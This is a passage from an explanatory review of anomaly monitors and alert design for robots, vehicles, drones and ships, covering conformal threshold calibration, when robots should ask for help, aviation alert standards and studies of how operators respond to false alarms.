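3. Add one to the number of runs, multiply by the share of runs that should stay free of alarms, and round up if necessary: 10 × 0.8 = 8.
4. Take the eighth-lowest score, 4.4, as the threshold.

If a new normal run resembles the nine past runs, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 4.4 only if it takes one of the two highest places, which has a probability of 2 in 10.

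*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states the bound as the probability of a false alarm at any point during a new successful run, so the second step uses the highest score. A threshold that allows 5% false alarms at each moment is much weaker, because it would cause at least one false alarm in 92% of runs with 50 independent moments. Römer and colleagues got their best overall results with a threshold calculated separately for each moment, but they note that the conformal bound does not cover this method.

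Stricter bounds need more runs. For a 5% bound, the third step would give 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there is no tenth score, so the designers would need at least 19 runs. With ten calibration runs for each real task, Römer and colleagues could not have obtained a bound below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Leaving out the "add one" step can raise the real bound well above the target when there are few runs. With ten runs and a target of 10%, the designers would select the ninth score instead of the tenth, and the real bound would be 18%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits this correction and treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

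The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. Technically, the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the calibration and new runs is equally likely. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a monitor for a two-armed robot, warns that changed surroundings, different operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors can break this condition. Park and colleagues add that unseen tasks are not available for calibration.

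Römer and colleagues set target false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but their two conformal thresholds flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs. They attribute this to testing in altered conditions as well as normal ones. This limitation matters because operators most need an anomaly monitor when conditions change.

Even when the condition holds, the bound limits only the average false alarm rate over all contexts. Suppose 90% of a robot's runs are in dry weather and 10% in rain. The monitor could raise false alarms in half of the rainy runs and none of the dry ones and still meet a 5% bound. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant called Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates each category of data separately. Designers could use it to give rain its own threshold, but a 5% bound would require at least 19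 normal runs in the rain.

Calibrating on normal runs can bound the false-alarm rate, but not the miss rate. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents as an advantage that the false-alarm bound holds largely regardless of how the monitor computes its scores. A monitor that assigns random scores can therefore meet a 5% bound while missing about 95% of anomalies.

Designers need examples of the situations a monitor must catch in order to bound its misses. Luo and colleagues calibrate a driver warning system on recorded situations in which another road user came too close. Their software predicts how close others will come, and they set the alert threshold so that at most a chosen share of dangerous situations, such as 5%, pass without an alert. A 5% bound requires more than 19 dangerous examples, and they recommend about 30. A standard statistical bound with 95% confidence would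 need about 600.

With too few dangerous examples, a system can limit misses only by sending alerts much more often. Luo and colleagues prove that if a system ranks new situations against nine past dangerous ones and must keep misses to 5%, it will raise false alarms in at least half of all safe situations. In their tests on real driving and robot grasping, systems with enough data met the bound on misses, often with less than 1% false alarms.

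The drawback of using few examples is that misses may cluster, even though each dangerous situation has a low chance of being missed. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who will probably never have more than one collision, but a company running a large fleet could face several misses at once.

Examples of safe situations can help too. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that, in tests with a simulated-flight controller for a quadcopter, its method gave fewer false alarms when it used both safe and unsafe flights than when it used only one type. With 25 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate the method could guarantee was 1 in 26, or about 4%.

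A bound on misses covers only dangers that resemble the recorded ones. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) also controls the miss rate, for camera-based alarms. Relying on recorded dangers may be reasonable there because developers can collect many images of fires, but it is much harder to justify for a contextual anomaly that nobody has seen before.

### Asking for help when it is likely to work

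An accurate alert is still a waste of time if the operator cannot improve the situation. An alternative is to send an alert when its expected benefit exceeds the cost of interrupting the operator:

(*P*(recovery with help) − *P*(recovery alone)) × value of recovery > cost of interruption

Suppose that recovery saves ten minutes and interrupting the operator takes one. If a robot is deep in mud, help raises its chance of getting free from 5% to 10%, so asking saves half a minute on average. If it is at a blocked passage, directions raise its chance of getting through from 10% to 80%, so asking saves seven minutes on average. Even if the mud produces a higher anomaly score, only the blocked passage justifies an alert, because asking there saves more time than the interruption takes.

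*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trained to make this kind of judgement while exploring tunnels. A remote operator could help by placing waypoints on a map for the robot to follow. The software uses the robot's recent movement, the area explored, the time since the last alert and a map of nearby obstacles to estimate the total future reward from asking for help and from carrying on. It then chooses the option with the higher estimate. During training, the software also learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much a person's help will achieve.

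The training data came from 134 simulated missions. The robot earned a point for each step in which it explored new ground and lost one otherwise. An alert earned between 6 and 11 points if the operator intervened and the robot then made progress, but lost a point if the robot made none. If nobody intervened, the alert earned a point if the robot stayed stuck and lost one if it got moving by itself.

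This reward credits an alert with all the progress after an intervention, including any the robot would have made alone. To measure the effect of the interventions, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more on average with help.

Fixed thresholds served as the baseline for the learned policy. They sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 cm in over 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. In simulations with expert-like help, the robot explored 199 m² with the fixed thresholds and 232 m² with the learned policy. It explored 219 m² with a simpler rule, which triggered a request for help when the robot's predicted progress without help was low and the predicted benefit from help was high enough. Using the two predictions without learning a full policy therefore gave more than half of the improvement.

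In the field study, 20 people supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor area. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with fixed thresholds and one with the learned policy. They also had to check objects that the robot had identified, so they could not watch it all the time.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
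|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that succeeded | None | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Recovery time after an alert (s) | None | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more and sent 37% fewer alerts than with fixed thresholds, and people reported a lower workload. The differences in trust and recovery time were not statistically significant. Multiplying the averages suggests that successful alerts fell only from about 8 to 7 per session, while unsuccessful ones fell from about 9 to 4. Most of the alerts the learned policy avoided would therefore probably not have helped.

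The evidence is stronger for the larger area and lower workload than for the differences in the number of alerts and their success rate, which only just reached significance (*p* = 0.042 and 0.048). The definition of success may also favour the learned policy. An alert counted as successful if the operator intervened and the robot made progress before the next alert or the end of the session. The learned policy gave fewer alerts, so the robot had longer to make that progress, about 56 seconds on average compared with 35.

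Most participants were novices, and the study covered one task in one environment. It also did not test the simpler rule based on the two predictions, so it does not show whether the full policy is worth the extra complexity outside simulation. Jiang and colleagues add that their simulated operators always responded at once, whereas real operators may respond late or ignore an alert.

The study did not report how often the robot needed help but failed to ask. For a robot exploring a tunnel, such a miss mainly causes delay. A car trained in the same way might learn not to alert operators to a hazard because they had rarely managed to help with it before. Such a car would need a separate rule for danger, such as an automatic stop, that applies whether or not an operator is likely to help.

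## What the operator sees and hears

Once a monitor triggers an alert, the operator has to work out what is wrong and what to do, often from a sound and a line of text. Pilots of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, used to receive the message "aircraft not close to assigned altitude". *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) describes two possible causes that need different responses. If the aircraft is in a mode that gives priority to speed, it temporarily disregards its assigned altitude and later corrects itself. If the speed lever in the control station is not fully forward, which saves fuel, the aircraft will not correct itself. The message was the same in both cases, so pilots had to check several other displays to tell them apart.

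### Rewriting a bad alert

The table breaks an alert into nine parts and rewrites the Reaper message for the case of the speed lever. The figures are invented.

| Part | Rewritten alert |
|---|---|
| Urgency level | Caution |
| Sound or vibration | One chime |
| Place on the display | Top of the alert list, with the aircraft highlighted on the map |
| What is abnormal | Altitude 14,200 ft, falling 100 ft a minute |
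| Compared with what | Assigned 15,000 ft, normally within 200 ft |
| Likely cause | Speed lever not fully forward; aircraft will not correct itself |
| Suggested action | Move lever fully forward |
| Time left | 7 minutes until it reaches the bottom of its airspace at 13,500 ft |
| Acknowledging and silencing | One press stops the chime, but the text stays until the altitude is back in range |

If the aircraft is in the mode that prioritizes speed, it may be best not to alert the crew unless the aircraft fails to return to its altitude. When the FAA, the US aviation regulator, proposed new rules for cockpit alerts in 2009, it advised against alerts for conditions the crew does not need to know about.

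Cook and Smallman point out that the drone's systems already held the information needed to interpret such alerts, but did not combine it. If another system cannot identify the cause, its alert could list what to check, such as the speed mode and the lever, which would still be more useful than the original message.

The rewritten alert has about 40 words, which take ten seconds to read at four words a second. That is acceptable with seven minutes left, but a car approaching a stopped school bus may have only seven seconds. One solution is to show the most important parts first. Cook and Smallman asked eight US Air Force drone trainers what they would need from a future anomaly detector. The trainers wanted to see the general type of anomaly and its severity at once, but were willing to look up details such as the problem's exact duration.

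Cockpit messages are much shorter. Guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2013) recommends a general heading, the subsystem or location, and the condition, which might give "FUEL 1 LOW". Such a short message works because it directs the crew to a checklist with the full procedure. Unforeseen anomalies have no checklist, so alerts about them have to include more of the explanation.

### Why aviation ranks alerts by urgency

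The US rule on alerts in airliner cockpits, 14 CFR 25.1322, dates from 1977 and originally prescribed coloured lights. The FAA replaced it in 2010 because newer systems that combine sight, sound and touch were better at alerting crews and helping them decide what to do. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), the present text, requires an alert to help the crew identify the problem and determine what action to take, if any. It ranks alerts by how urgently the crew must know about the problem and respond. The rule also sets the alert colours, as reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR 25.1322* (2010).

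| Level | When the crew must know | When the crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

Ranking alerts by urgency shows the crew which to deal with first. A slow fuel leak and a stall, in which the wings lose lift, can both destroy an aircraft. But the crew may have an hour to deal with the leak and only seconds to recover from the stall. If the system ranked alerts only by how bad the outcome could be, it would give both the same priority.

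To set an alert's urgency level, designers need an estimate of the time left to prevent harm, because an anomaly score does not measure urgency. A carnival float at the kerb may score higher than a car approaching a stopped school bus at 50 km/h, although the car needs a response much sooner. The urgency level can rise as the time left runs out. At 50 km/h, a bus 500 metres ahead is 36 seconds away and might justify a caution, while a bus 100 metres ahead would justify a warning.

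Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, so a pilot who is looking out of the window can still hear or feel the alert. The FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), which gives guidance on complying with this requirement, covers visual, aural and tactile signals. Crews can normally acknowledge an alert and silence it. But for the most time-critical alerts, the US Department of Transportation recommends a distinctive tone that repeats until the condition ends and that the crew cannot cancel, unless it interferes with their response. The display should give these alerts the highest priority and show either a short text such as "WINDSHEAR" or a graphic that guides the pilot.

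A tone that nobody can cancel would be a poor choice for many of the monitors in earlier sections, since most of their alerts are false. The aviation rule requires designers to minimise the effects of false alerts and to give the crew a way to suppress signals from a faulty alerting system that distracts them. The crew must not be able to operate this control by accident or out of habit, and the display must clearly show when an alert is off.

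The rule also requires alerts to remain intelligible when several occur together, a concern that became prominent after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It requires the system to remove an alert once the condition has ended, which keeps a cockpit display up to date. But a car can pass a school bus within seconds, before a remote operator has looked at the screen, so the system should also keep a record of brief anomalies that the operator can review.

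### Showing the expected range

The simplest way to explain a contextual anomaly is to show the expected range beside the actual value. In the earlier invented example of a spacecraft battery, 20 °C was normal with the heater on and abnormal with it off. An alert reading "Battery 20 °C, expected 2–14 °C with heater off" shows the operator both the size of the deviation and the context that makes it abnormal, neither of which is clear from "Battery 20 °C" alone.

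Including the context also helps the operator notice when the monitor has identified the situation incorrectly. Suppose a display reads "50 km/h, limit 50 km/h, no school bus", but the camera image beside it shows a bus with its lights flashing. An operator who looks at both can see that the limit is wrong. If the display showed only the speed and the limit, it would give the operator no sign that the monitor had missed the bus, and the speed would seem acceptable.

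There is some evidence that operators want this information. Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 people with experience of unmanned aircraft and boats, and found that some operators wrote on their screens with dry-erase markers. They marked important indicators and noted starting values to compare with the live readings. Earlier researchers had seen nuclear plant operators use similar methods. One interviewee said it felt as if 90% of their training was about working around the system's shortcomings.

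These habits show that the displays lacked a reference value, but not how much faster or more accurate operators would be if the software supplied one. Cook and Smallman also recommend showing trends, so that operators can act before a value leaves its normal range. For example, if a battery warmed from 8 to 13 °C in ten minutes with its heater off, an operator could investigate while the temperature was still within that range.

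### Stating the system's confidence

A statement such as "90% confident" is ambiguous. It could mean that the alert is 90% likely to be real, that the stated cause is 90% likely to be correct, or that the robot has a 90% chance of completing its task. An operator deciding whether to take over mainly needs to know the robot's chance of completing the task without help.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) ran an online experiment in which people supervised a simulated robot that had to cross a grid. Participants could switch between driving the robot themselves and letting it drive, and some first received the robot's assessment of how well it was likely to do. These assessments brought people's use of autonomous control more into line with the robot's actual ability and improved performance, but people's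 ratings of their trust rose only slightly. Their use of the controls is the more useful measure here, because a confidence display is meant to help people choose when to take over.

The robot's assessment came from simulating the task beforehand with its own model of the world. If something happens that the model does not include, such as a flooded path, the robot's confidence may stay too high. In *Event-Triggered Robot Self-Assessment to Aid in Autonomy Adjustment* (2024), Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir have the robot compare its observations with its predictions as it moves. When the two differ too much, the robot reassesses its chances of success and alerts the operator to the result. The new assessment still depends on the robot's model.

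A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. Loukas and colleagues' language models gave confidences from 5% to 95% for driving scenes that were all anomalous. The monitor's own record is a better source for the figure. If only 6% of similar alerts have been real, the display could show that percentage. Operators would then know not to assume that the alert is correct, but they might also be tempted to ignore it. Such an alert therefore needs something they can check quickly, such as a camera image.

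### Giving a reason

Explaining why a robot failed can help non-experts fix the problem. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed non-experts a simulated household robot failing at tasks that involved picking up and moving objects. They tested how well different types of explanation helped people identify the failure and a solution. The most effective explanations described both the circumstances of the failure and what the robot had already done. "I found the cup but could not pick it up because a box is in front of it" is more useful than "I could not pick up the cup", because it suggests moving the box. A second experiment found that explanations generated by a model worked about as well as handwritten ones, even in an office the model had not been trained on.

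For more complex tasks, designers often use a model of transparency by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), from *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*. It divides the information a system can give into three levels:

1. what it is doing and trying to achieve
2. why it is doing this
3. what it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and a software assistant recommended two plans for each mission. Each person did eight missions with the first level of information, eight with the first two and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions, the assistant's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. With more information, people made better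 decisions and trusted the assistant more, without taking longer to respond or reporting a higher workload.

More detail does not always help operators. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues had people guide a simulated convoy while a software agent suggested route changes, about a third of which were wrong. People who were given the agent's reasons performed better and accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who were given none. But people who were given additional detail about the reasoning performed worse and accepted more wrong suggestions than those given only the reasons.

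Explanations can also make people trust a system when they should not. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging reviews and answering logic questions. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct, and did not make the combined decisions more accurate. These were text tasks without an emergency, so the effect on operators could be larger or smaller. In Kaufman and colleagues' driving-video study, by contrast, obviously wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in a car that was driving normally.

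A reason is therefore most worth giving when the operator can check it against something else. "Speed lever not fully forward" is easy to check, because the pilot can look at the lever. "The scene is unusual because of complex interactions" gives an operator nothing to check, but may still sound convincing. The reason should also be brief when time is short. Mercado and colleagues found no delay from extra information, but their participants were choosing plans, not responding to an obstacle seconds away. A warning about the school bus should start with the required action, and the explanation can follow once the car has stopped.

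### An anomaly interface for Mars data

*Lessons from the Development of an Anomaly Detection Interface* (Wright, Nemere and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for scientists working on NASA's Perseverance rover. The tool finds anomalies in measurements of Martian rocks rather than faults in the rover, and its interface is an example of how experts can check a monitor's reasons in practice.

The rover's PIXL instrument directs X-rays at about 4,000 points on a rock. The elements at each point give off X-rays at characteristic energies, which appear as peaks in a graph called a spectrum. A crystal can also scatter the beam and create a peak that scientists may mistake for an element. PIXL has two detectors at different angles. An element normally produces a peak in both, but scattering by a crystal usually affects only one detector at a given energy. The software therefore looks for peaks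 that differ between the detectors. Such a peak is a contextual anomaly because its height may be normal, but the other detector's reading makes it suspicious.

The interface shows the number of suspicious peaks at each energy and lists them individually. When a scientist selects a peak, the interface shows its position on the original spectrum, and the scientist can confirm the detection or mark it as false. A map of the peaks over a photograph of the rock shows where crystals may be.

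Their corrections improved the software. During development, a scientist noticed that it had labelled a difference between the detectors as crystal scattering when the cause was the rock's rough surface. Roughness weakens one detector's signal across the whole spectrum, while scattering affects a narrow range of energies. Wright and colleagues therefore added a separate category for roughness.

In a test, the software was correct on 93.4% of 152 spectra. The researchers had started with 213, but excluded 16 on which two scientists disagreed and 45 that only one scientist had labelled. The disputed spectra were probably among the hardest, so accuracy on all the data may be lower. About half the original sample were spectra the software had flagged, so the result does not show what share of its detections would be correct in daily use.

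More than 97 scientists were using the tool daily about a year after its release. Wright and colleagues counted over 80 mentions of it in the team's online discussions, including 39 about interpretations of rocks that would otherwise have been hard to make and 28 about corrections of errors in the analysis. There was no comparison group, so these figures show that scientists found the tool useful but don't measure how much it improved their work. The scientists also had far longer to examine each anomaly than a driver or pilot would. The method finds only types of anomaly that scientists have described, so it cannot be relied on to detect entirely new ones.

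### A prototype for monitoring ships

Operators of coastal traffic services have less time, and may have to persuade someone else to act. In July 2018 the car carrier Makassar Highway left its planned route and ran aground off Sweden while the only officer on the bridge was disoriented and partly incapacitated. Operators at a traffic service on shore noticed only after the accident that the ship appeared to be lying still. The ship was outside their area, and traffic services monitor about 10% of Sweden's coastline.

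Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues (2025), in *Assisting anomaly detection in maritime shore-based operator work*, designed AUTOMON, a system to catch such deviations earlier. It would compare a ship with its voyage plan and with the usual movements of ships of its size and type. It would also use past data to recognise deviations that are routine for that ship. The prototype had three screens. One showed traffic along the whole coast. Another showed a sea chart with a text box that described the anomaly and suggested a solution. The third showed details such as the ship's speed and draught.

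Four operators tried it in a simulator laboratory, with one scenario about a grounding and one about a collision. There was no working detector, because the researchers controlled the scenarios from another desk in the room. The operators liked the idea of getting earlier warnings and suggested actions, but they had several objections:

- **Too little time.** The grounding happened within two minutes of the start. Operators wanted suggestions that looked 10 to 15 minutes ahead.
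- **Too little explanation.** They wanted to know how the system had found the anomaly and what its suggestion was based on. They proposed a timeline for replaying the ship's movements and radio calls.
- **No confirmation.** The suggested messages were too terse to help a crew much, and operators needed to see whether the ship had received a message and acted on it.
- **Unclear responsibility.** Operators asked whether they should leave their own area unattended to deal with an alert elsewhere, possibly in waters they did not know.
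- **A different job.** They currently look for problems and give ships information in advance. They worried that they would instead wait for alerts and start giving ships instructions, although the ship's master is responsible for navigation.

One operator thought an automatic message to the ship would be useful at four in the morning, when everyone is tired, because it would give them time to prepare a proper call. This suggests that even a basic message can help if it gives the operator time to think. Before using the system, the service would still have to decide who has the authority to respond, since a better text box would not settle that.

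The evidence from this trial is limited. Three of the four operators had taken part in the project's earlier workshops on how operators spot anomalies. Each simulator session lasted about 20 minutes, and the operators said they had too little time to learn the system. They also wanted to see normal traffic before each incident. The trial identified problems in the design, but it could not measure whether AUTOMON would prevent accidents or how operators would cope with false alarms.

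### What the US military requires for autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (version of 25 January 2023), sets policy for weapons that can select or attack targets with some autonomy. It requires interfaces that let operators make informed decisions about attacking targets. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, for example because it clearly separates what they need to do from what the system will do. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

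The directive separately requires technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. It does not specify urgency levels, require the system to report a confidence level, or set a minimum time for an operator to respond. A designer could satisfy "transparent feedback" with anything from a status light to a detailed explanation, so the feedback operators get depends heavily on how the military tests each weapon. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles.

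These requirements may have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump called for an updated directive, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that his memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update it.

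## Whether operators judge alerts correctly

An operator who notices an alert still has to decide whether it is correct. Monitors raise false alarms and miss anomalies, so the appropriate response depends on the actual situation as well as the alert.

| | There is an anomaly | There is no anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Act on it | Dismiss it |
| No alert | Catch what the monitor missed | Leave the system alone |

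If an alert sounds as a car approaches a stopped school bus at 50 km/h, the operator should stop the car. If the bus is empty and parked in a lay-by, the operator should let the car continue. An operator who stops the car at every alert acts on every anomaly the monitor detects but never dismisses a false alarm. A fair test therefore has to measure how often operators act on real anomalies, dismiss real anomalies, act on false alarms and dismiss false alarms.

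### Compliance and reliance

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is not acting while none does. In his analysis, compliance should depend only on the share of alerts that are real (the PPV), and reliance only on the share of silent periods in which nothing is wrong.

For the hypothetical monitor described earlier, with a 92% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, fewer than 2% of alerts are real, but more than 99.9% of the times it stays silent, there is no anomaly. An operator should therefore check each alert but can rely on the monitor when it is silent.

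False alarms can also make people less likely to trust that all is well when no alarm sounds. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, 2006; published as a journal paper in 2007) had 32 undergraduates track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. In half of the 30-second trials, the gauge left its permitted range and the students had to press a key.

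Some students had no aid, and some had an aid that was always right. The others had one of two aids that were right in 60% of the 80 trials. One raised 32 false alarms but missed no failures, while the other missed 32 of the 40 failures but raised no false alarms. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect, and the screen showed after each trial whether they had answered correctly.

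| Aid | True alerts acted on | False alarms dismissed | Missed failures caught | Normal silent trials left alone | Response time after a true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 96% | None occurred | None occurred | 93% | 0.41 s |
| False alarms | 93% | 65% | None occurred | 92% | 1.69 s |
| Misses | 100% | None occurred | 95% | 82% | 0.37 s |

Students whose aid raised false alarms still acted on nearly all the true alerts, but took about four times as long as those with a perfect aid. They were even slower than students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds. Dixon and colleagues think the slower students were checking the gauge before responding, but these students still wrongly accepted about a third of the false alarms.

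The false alarms also reduced reliance. This aid never missed a problem, so the students could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. But they tracked the target worse than students with no aid, even in trials without an alert, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge. Misses also reduced reliance but had no measurable effect on compliance.

Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The extra alerts may have distracted the students, or the students may have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may lower people's trust in the whole system. This difference could be much larger in real operations, because nobody tells an operator about a miss at the end of each trial. The invented monitor produces about 18 false alarms an hour but only one miss every 35 hours.

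The participants were students doing an abstract task, with only seven or eight people in each group. Earlier experiments used pilots, who flew simulated drones while an automated aid monitored the aircraft's systems. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tracked the pilots' eyes. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' gaze towards the system gauges and away from their other tasks. The results of the drone experiments leaned the same way as those of the student experiment, but there was too little data to settle the question.

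Results from other experiments conflict on whether misses or false alarms are worse. Schuler's dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), which reviews this research, describes a study in which student pilots watched for conflicts with other aircraft. They performed better with an aid that raised four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each error. In an experiment with a simulated chemical plant, people reacted more strongly to misses than to false alarms. Schuler counts the experiment in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, among those in which false alarms affected more than just compliance.

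Schuler also combined data from experiments in which people did two tasks at once. People accepted alerts without checking more often when a larger share of the alerts were real, with a slope of 0.74. They relied on silence without checking more often when a larger share of the silences were right, with a slope of 0.89. Read as an ordinary slope, 0.74 means that if an aid's alerts are right ten percentage points more often, people accept them unchecked about seven points more often. People therefore adjust to an aid's accuracy, at least in experiments that give them enough practice to learn it.

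### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore alerts, or respond to them slowly, after many false alarms. Its strength depends on whether the operator can check if an alert is correct.

In four laboratory experiments published in 2014 and summarised by Schuler, Manzey and colleagues had participants act as chemical plant operators while doing other work. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were real, depending on the participant. When participants had no way to check the alarms, most either followed at least 90% of them or ignored at least 90%. Only participants for whom half the alarms or fewer were real ignored nearly all of them.

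Participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check the plant's raw data, even when checking took more effort. But they began ignoring alarms again when their other work became more demanding. A camera image beside an alert may therefore help little if the operator is too busy to look at it.

The comparison of losses used earlier to set a threshold also shows why checking matters so much. An operator can act on an alert, ignore it or check it first. If a check always shows whether the alert is correct, the only losses are the time spent checking and those from any action that turns out to be needed.

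Suppose that 6% of alerts are real, and that a needless stop counts as a loss of 1, ignoring a real anomaly as a loss of 100 and looking at an image as a loss of 0.1. The average loss per alert is then 0.94 for acting on every alert, 6 for ignoring them all and 0.1 for checking the image each time. An operator without an image should therefore stop the car at every alert, even though 94% of the stops are needless. Few people would keep doing that for long, and the needless stops could themselves be dangerous.

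When people cannot check whether an alert is real, they sometimes follow alerts about as often as the alerts are right, a habit called probability matching. If 70% of alerts are real and the operator follows a random 70% of them, the operator is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. An operator who followed every alert would be right in 70% of cases.

Recent evidence from drivers suggests that false alarms can cancel the benefit of warnings even when most warnings are right. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed licensed drivers short dashcam videos and asked them to find hazards. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and the warning system missed 20% of hazards but raised no false alarms. Beeps helped drivers find the hazard faster, and those that sounded half a second before it began helped most.

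In the second experiment, with 48 drivers, only half of the videos contained a hazard. The beeps were correct 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group found hazards faster or more accurately than without beeps, and a statistical test favoured the conclusion that the beeps had no effect.

However, the drivers were mostly young adults who had nothing to do except watch for hazards, and they were already about 93% accurate at locating them. Warnings might help distracted drivers more. Song and Wolfe also cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with imperfect warnings than with none. Their own study had at least 20 false alarms in a session, while several studies in which false alarms did little damage had eight or fewer.

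Earlier warnings give people more time but can cause more false alarms. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that a threat may disappear after an early alert, which then looks false to the driver. A school bus might switch off its signals while a car is still 200 metres away. An alert that records why it sounded could help an operator tell a threat that has ended from a detector error.

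An alert can also be technically correct but useless in context. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* calls such alerts nuisance alarms, and gives small fluctuations and information unrelated to safety as common causes. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a qualitative study of nuclear power plant operators, links frequent and false alarms to stress and difficulty recognising critical alerts. It does not measure how many real alerts the operators missed.

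### When an aid is worse than none

A commonly cited rule from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon is that an aid is worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70% of the time. According to Schuler, they took 35 results from 20 studies, compared people's performance with and without an aid, and fitted a line relating the aid's benefit to its reliability. The benefit reached zero at a reliability of about 0.70. Reliability explained 41% of the variation between results, so most of the variation came from something else.

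The experiment by Dixon and colleagues shows one reason the rule is too simple. Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials, but only people whose aid gave false alarms did clearly worse at the gauge task than people with no aid. People whose aid missed failures detected failures about as accurately and quickly as people with no aid, though they appeared to track less well.

The figure is also misleading when anomalies are rare. If one window in 1,000 is anomalous, a monitor that never sends an alert is correct 99.9% of the time but detects no anomalies. The hypothetical monitor described earlier is correct about 95% of the time, far above the 70% line, even though nearly all its alerts are false. In the student experiment, by contrast, failures occurred in half of the trials.

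An accurate aid may bring little benefit if people don't use it well. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave people a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. It would have been right about 93% of the time if misses and false alarms were equally likely. But people gave its advice too little weight, and a person with the aid worked much less efficiently than two people working together.

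Designers cannot tell from a reliability figure alone whether the monitor will help, so they need to compare operators with and without it on the actual task, using a realistic number of anomalies.

### Alerts that show how likely they are to be real

A likelihood alert has several levels, such as "possible anomaly" and "likely anomaly". Operators can use the levels to see which alerts deserve attention first, but the levels do not make the monitor better at detecting anomalies.

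The invented monitor produces 5,087 alerts over 100,000 windows, of which 92 are real. Designers could label its scores from 1.64 to 3.09 "possible" and higher scores "likely".

| Label | Alerts | Real anomalies | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 148 | 48 | 32% |
| Possible | 4,939 | 44 | 0.9% |

An operator could check the 148 "likely" alerts immediately. But if the operator learned to ignore the "possible" alerts, almost half of the anomalies the monitor detected would go unhandled. Likelihood alerts reduce this problem only if operators also have time to check the lower-level alerts or another safeguard covers them.

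Experiments have had mixed results. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, cite research in which people made more accurate decisions with three-level alerts than with simple ones. Schuler describes a 1988 experiment in which four-level alerts helped only when the participants' other task was difficult. Only six students took part, but each did about 8,000 trials. In a 2017 radar experiment, likelihood alerts did not help people distinguish submarines from other objects, but did change how readily they reported a submarine.

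Telling people how often alerts are correct may work better than telling them the hit rate, the share of anomalies the monitor catches, because a hit rate alone does not show whether an alert is probably real. In a combat identification task that Schuler describes, people relied on an aid more appropriately when they knew how often its identifications were correct. In another experiment, telling people the hit rate did not improve their performance.

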